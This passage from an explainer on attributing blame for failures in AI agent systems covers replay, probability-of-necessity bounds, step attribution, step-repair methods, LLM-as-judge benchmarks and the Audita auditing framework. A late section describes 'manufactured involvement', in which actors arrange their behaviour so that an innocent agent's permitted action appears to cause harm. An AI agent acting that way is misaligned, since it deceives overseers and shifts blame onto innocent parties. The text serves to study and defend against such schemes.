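Replaying calls to outside services causes a different problem, because a payment company would charge the customer again and a website may have changed since the incident. *Causal Agent Replay* uses mocked tools, which return prepared answers and change nothing, and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. But a mocked tool may have no prepared answer if the changed agent requests something the original agent didn't. A replay that can change only the agent's steps also can't identify a lost message as a cause, as Sharma's simulated payments showed.

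An investigator who has to repeat the owner's actions in the re-run should state that condition in the finding, for example "given that the owner deleted the file at 01:30, the note made no difference".

### Why one re-run is not enough

Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the record of a successful run may not establish whether another run would give the same result, because an agent may act differently each time.

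Turning down a model's randomness doesn't guarantee that a re-run will match the original. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, which sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting that always picks the likeliest next token (a word or part of a word). The model returned 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They differed because the server's results depend slightly on how many requests it processes together, and a corrected version gave the same output every time. A single local model with a fixed seed also replayed exactly in the tests for *Causal Agent Replay*. Exact replay still requires the same hardware and software, and an outside company may have replaced either since the incident.

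The result of a replay is therefore a proportion of runs. A single run in which the file survives without the note proves little, because the file might also have survived in another run with the note.

### From fifty runs to one night

Suppose the investigator runs the night 50 times with the note and 50 times without it:

| | File lost | File survives |
|---|---|---|
| Note written | 30 | 20 |
| Note left out | 10 | 40 |

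The note raises the chance of loss from 20% to 60% on such nights in general, but the investigator wants to know about one night on which the agent wrote the note and the file disappeared. The probability of necessity is the probability that, on a night when both happened, the file would have survived without the note.

No run can show what happens both with and without the note, but the two proportions put bounds on how often the loss depended on the note. In a set of 100 possible nights, each with a fixed result under both conditions, the file might be lost on 60 nights with the note and on 20 without it. At most 20 of the 60 losses would then have happened anyway, so at least 40 depended on the note.

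Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published general bounds of this kind in 2000. If p₁ is the chance of the outcome with the action and p₀ the chance without it, then:

max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

Here the lower bound is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6 = 2/3. The upper bound is 1, because 0.8/0.6 is more than 1. The probability that the note was necessary is therefore at least 2/3, under these assumptions:

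- **The night resembles the runs.** Nothing missing from the restored state may have affected both the agent's choice and the file's fate. If the owner had told both agents by telephone to clear out old files, the runs would not represent that night. The technical name for this condition is exogeneity.
- **The other actors respond as they would have.** This includes the second agent, which must be the same model with the same instructions.
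- **The proportions are accurate.** With only 50 runs in each set, a standard 95% interval for the lower bound runs from about 0.39 to 0.82. With 500 runs in each set and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.60 to 0.72.

If the note could never save a file that would otherwise have been lost, the probability is exactly 2/3. The earlier estimate of the owner's response to reports also relied on this condition, called monotonicity. It would fail here if the second agent sometimes responded to a note by asking the owner first. If the choice were made anew and independently, as Beckers assumes, the probability would be 80%.

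The probability of necessity can be 0 even when the action was a cause, because it misses the same causes as the but-for test. On the late-preemption night, for example, p₁ = p₀ = 1, so the lower bound and the exact value are both 0.

To detect such causes, the investigator needs another set of runs that reproduces the witness from the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, meaning the conditions to hold fixed, here by blocking the job's deletion. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, automate the search for witnesses by sampling many choices of what to hold fixed and averaging the results. Their score agreed with the definition of actual causality on ten checks, but sampling can miss a rare choice that would have revealed the dependence.

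### Finding the step that mattered

*Causal Agent Replay* provides five interventions: redraw the agent's choice at a step, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history, or switch to another model from that step on. To find a cause when the investigator does not know which step to change, the software redraws the agent's choice at each step in turn and continues the episode from there.

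Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so a step with no influence can seem important. The paper addresses this by identifying the latest step at which redrawing still changes the chance of the bad outcome by more than sampling error. After that step, the agent is committed to the outcome. In a test with three artificial steps, the method correctly identified the middle one.

In another test, the bad outcome occurred only if two particular steps both went wrong. When examined one at a time, each of the two seemed responsible for almost the whole effect. Shapley values gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step about 0, adding up to 0.909 against a true total of 0.91. These tests show that the estimators work on small models with a planted answer, but not that they work on a real agent.

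Mahale examined the problem of redrawn later steps in a chain of four. The agent looks something up and later acts on it, and the other two steps have no influence on the outcome. The table gives the effect of redrawing each step in one example run:

| Step | Later steps drawn afresh | Later steps keep their random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No influence | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Looks something up | −0.50 | −0.50 |
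| 3. No influence | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Acts on the result | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If later steps draw new random numbers, steps 1 and 2 have the same effect in every run, so you can't tell them apart by the size of their effect. If later steps reuse the random numbers from the recorded run, they change only when their inputs change, and steps without influence score 0.

But a score of 0 doesn't prove that a step had no influence. In about one run in ten, the lookup step scored 0 because its direct effect and its effect through step 4 cancelled out. A step at which the agent always makes the same choice also scores 0, because a new draw repeats the old action. An agent that writes the note every time would seem harmless on this test, so the investigator has to force a different action, as in step 4 of the procedure.

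Mahale also compared the rule from *Causal Agent Replay* with choosing the step that had the largest effect when the random numbers were held fixed. The rule chose step 4 in all 60 trials, and the alternative chose step 2 in 52. Mahale considers both defensible, since the outcome became settled at step 4 but step 2 was the choice that made the difference. An incident report that names "the step that caused the failure" therefore needs to define that phrase. Mahale has designed an experiment to test whether ordinary monitoring tools identify the steps that mattered, but has not run it because it needs a live system.

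#### Keeping the random choices the same

Giving a language model the same random numbers in a modified re-run doesn't ensure that it makes the same choices. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a random number between 0 and 1 selects one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the recorded run, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the re-run. The random number 0.45 selects the first token in the recorded run and the second in the re-run, although the second token is no more likely than before. For this choice, the two runs select the same token 80% of the time.

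Maximal coupling uses both sets of probabilities to make the runs agree as often as possible, which is 90% here. In Mahale's simulation with 32 tokens, it gave 82.1% agreement, compared with 41.2% for shared random numbers. With up to 100,000 tokens and similar differences in probability, agreement fell as low as 0.4% with shared random numbers but stayed at 82% with maximal coupling. Mahale used artificial probabilities and did not test a language model.

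Maximal coupling is also an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. When applied directly to what happens to the file in the 50-run example, it makes as many nights as possible end the same way with and without the note, so the probability of necessity is exactly 2/3.

### Repairing a step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of a failed run by trying to fix it. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the software works out what would follow from each. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. The software keeps the smallest successful correction.

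The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across arithmetic problems, programming tasks, web research and medical questions. It repaired 52.4% of the arithmetic failures but only 21.9% of the web research failures, where the agent had often not found the information it needed. Asking the model to revise its own work repaired more of the programming failures (80.3% against 41.2%) but made larger changes. The programming figures are slightly inconsistent, because the 523 successes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 tasks.

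According to the paper's main text, only the programming tasks were re-run and a model predicted the outcomes of the other repairs, although the appendix also lists arithmetic among the re-run tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand for each of the two research benchmarks and found precision of 90.9% and 86.2%. The model that proposed corrections could also see the correct answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, results fell by 21 percentage points for web research and 6 for medical questions, so some repairs probably relied on it.

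Even with real re-runs, one success in three tries is weak evidence when the agent is unpredictable. In the folder example, the file survives in 40% of runs with the note. An investigator who made three irrelevant changes and ran the night once after each would see the file survive at least once with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Comparing the results with unchanged runs avoids crediting a change for a survival that happened by chance. A successful repair also shows only that the step could have prevented the failure.

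### Asking a language model to read the log

Replay is resource-intensive, and many old logs come from systems that nobody can restart. Qi and colleagues note that finding the responsible agent by hand doesn't scale to long runs. One alternative is to have a language model read the log and name the agent and step that caused the failure.

*Who and When*, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests this on logs of failed multi-agent runs. The best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model from 2024. Their judge read the 184 logs in three ways:

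| How the judge reads the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| One step at a time | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| By repeatedly halving it | 41.8% | 33.7% |

Judges in this test found the right step about twice as often as in the best 2025 result, but they were no better at finding the right agent. The figures don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

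The benchmark also labels only one culprit per log, although a failure can have several causes. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the logs, a verifier or coordinator that was not the labelled culprit stayed silent through the decisive error. A judge that named the silent agent as a further cause would get no credit for it.

### Audita: signed records, replay and separate findings

Du and Chen's system, Audita, combines better records with a formal definition of causation. They designed its five-stage method for groups of AI agents that direct machines, but it also fits software agents.

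In a system of signed records, each message between actors lists its author, its content, the earlier messages it acts on and the change it is meant to produce. The author signs the message cryptographically. At regular intervals, the system seals the messages so that anyone can detect later additions and deletions. For example, an agent's command to delete a file would include a reference to the request behind it and the expected result, which is that the file no longer exists.

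The system checks whether each expected change happened and whether an unbroken chain connects that change to the outcome. A command whose effect never reached the outcome gets a responsibility of 0.

To grade the remaining events, the system applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. It calculates the degree of responsibility as 1 divided by the sum of the number of events in the cause and the number of variables held fixed.

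The system removes each proposed cause, holds the fixed variables at their recorded values and runs the episode again. It reports the cause only if removing it lowers the risk of the outcome by at least a set margin. Exact replay requires fixed model versions and one run at a time. When the models run on an outside company's servers, the system estimates the fall in risk from repeated runs and gives a confidence level.

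Following the law of negligence, the final report makes separate findings on what each actor had to do, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted. For example, an agent that skipped its check when another copy of the file existed would have breached its duty without being a cause, while an agent that correctly carried out a mistaken instruction could be a cause without having breached its duty.

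#### Results

In one test, Du and Chen had language-model agents solve arithmetic problems together. A planner assigned the work, three agents solved the problem, another combined their answers using a stated rule, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen introduced faults and measured how far each method's responsibility scores were from the true ones, with 0 meaning no error.

| Method | Error |
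|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without findings on duty | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answers available | 0.170 |
| Audita, without them | 0.159 |

The judge did badly partly because it blamed only one agent, while 138 of the 145 harmful incidents involved both a solver and the agent that combined the answers. Shapley values beat Audita with the smallest model, by 0.041 to 0.111.

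Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot accidents with known causes. In 300 of them, an outside event caused the harm and no actor was responsible. Audita named nobody in these cases, but the language-model judges named a culprit in every run, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE".

Another pair of accidents had identical records, in which two controllers sent commands that could each have caused a collision. In one accident both commands took effect, so each controller had a responsibility of 1/2. In the other, a safety lock stopped the second command from reaching its machine, so the first controller had a responsibility of 1 and the second had 0. A method that reads only the commands must give the same answer for both accidents, so it must be wrong about at least one. Audita distinguished them every time, but it used evidence the judges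 didn't have about whether each command changed anything. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for recording effects than for Audita's reasoning. A folder log has the same gap if it lists two attempts to mark a file but not whether each attempt succeeded.

In 74 further accidents, a supervisor should have stopped the machines before a worker entered but did not. Audita blamed only the supervisor's omission. The judges blamed an innocent actor in 67–100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the supervisor.

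### Making an innocent action necessary

Du and Chen proved that actors can, without falsifying any record, arrange their own behaviour so that harm depends on an innocent actor's ordinary, permitted action. They call this manufactured involvement. The innocent action is necessary for the harm in the resulting situation, so both the but-for test and an accurate replay will identify it as a cause.

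In 600 simulated incidents involving two such schemes, the innocent actor's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time. Audita never found that actor culpable, because it finds an actor culpable only if the actor has broken one of its own duties. It also identified the schemer every time, by replacing the schemer's behaviour with a standard declared in advance and checking whether the harm still depended on the innocent action. Without a declared standard, Audita cannot make this check.

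This is a strong reason to keep findings on causation and duty separate. A rule that penalises an agent whenever replay shows its action was necessary would punish the innocent actor in all 600 cases and give others a reason to set up more such cases.

### How much the Audita results prove

The true answers in CulpaBench come from the same theory of causation that Audita applies. Du and Chen calculated them with a program that shares no code with Audita, so an error of 0 is good evidence that both programs follow the definition correctly, but it can't show that the definition is right. For example, the definition that the benchmark's builders choose determines whether an agent that copied the owner's mark shares responsibility for a deletion.

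The arithmetic test has a similar weakness. Without its findings on duty, Audita had the same error as changing one step at a time (0.408). Adding them reduced the error to 0.159, but the true scores also took duties into account. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts and changed only the list of duties, 69.8% of the findings on culpability changed. An owner who wants to use such findings first has to write a good list of the agent's duties.

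CulpaBench also omits the hardest case in the folder. In its preemption accidents, a safety stop cancels one command and a later command causes the harm. The accident would not have happened without the later command, so changing one step at a time also gives an error of 0. But on the late-preemption night, the job would have deleted the file if the agent had not. The definition identifies the agent as a cause that night by holding a variable fixed. CulpaBench doesn't test this step, because the definition gives the same result without it in all of the benchmark's accident types. Audita would drop the job's run at the check on effects. Whether its replay then confirmed the agent's deletion would depend on whether the replay also left the job out.

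The simulated accidents are based on 42 public records of robot accidents, and none of those records contains two causes that were each sufficient on its own. Calculation time roughly doubles with each additional candidate, from 0.92 seconds for 8 candidates to 62.1 seconds for 14.

Audita can't detect influence outside the recorded messages. In one experiment, Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between actors to unrecorded channels. Audita then missed responsibility worth 0.157, though it didn't assign any actor too much blame. The shared folder would be a difficult case, because its actors influence one another mainly by changing files. The second agent read a note, and the cleanup job looks for files without a hold, so the agent can influence both without sending a message. Audita could trace such influence only if every change to the folder, including the owner's, also produced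 a signed message.
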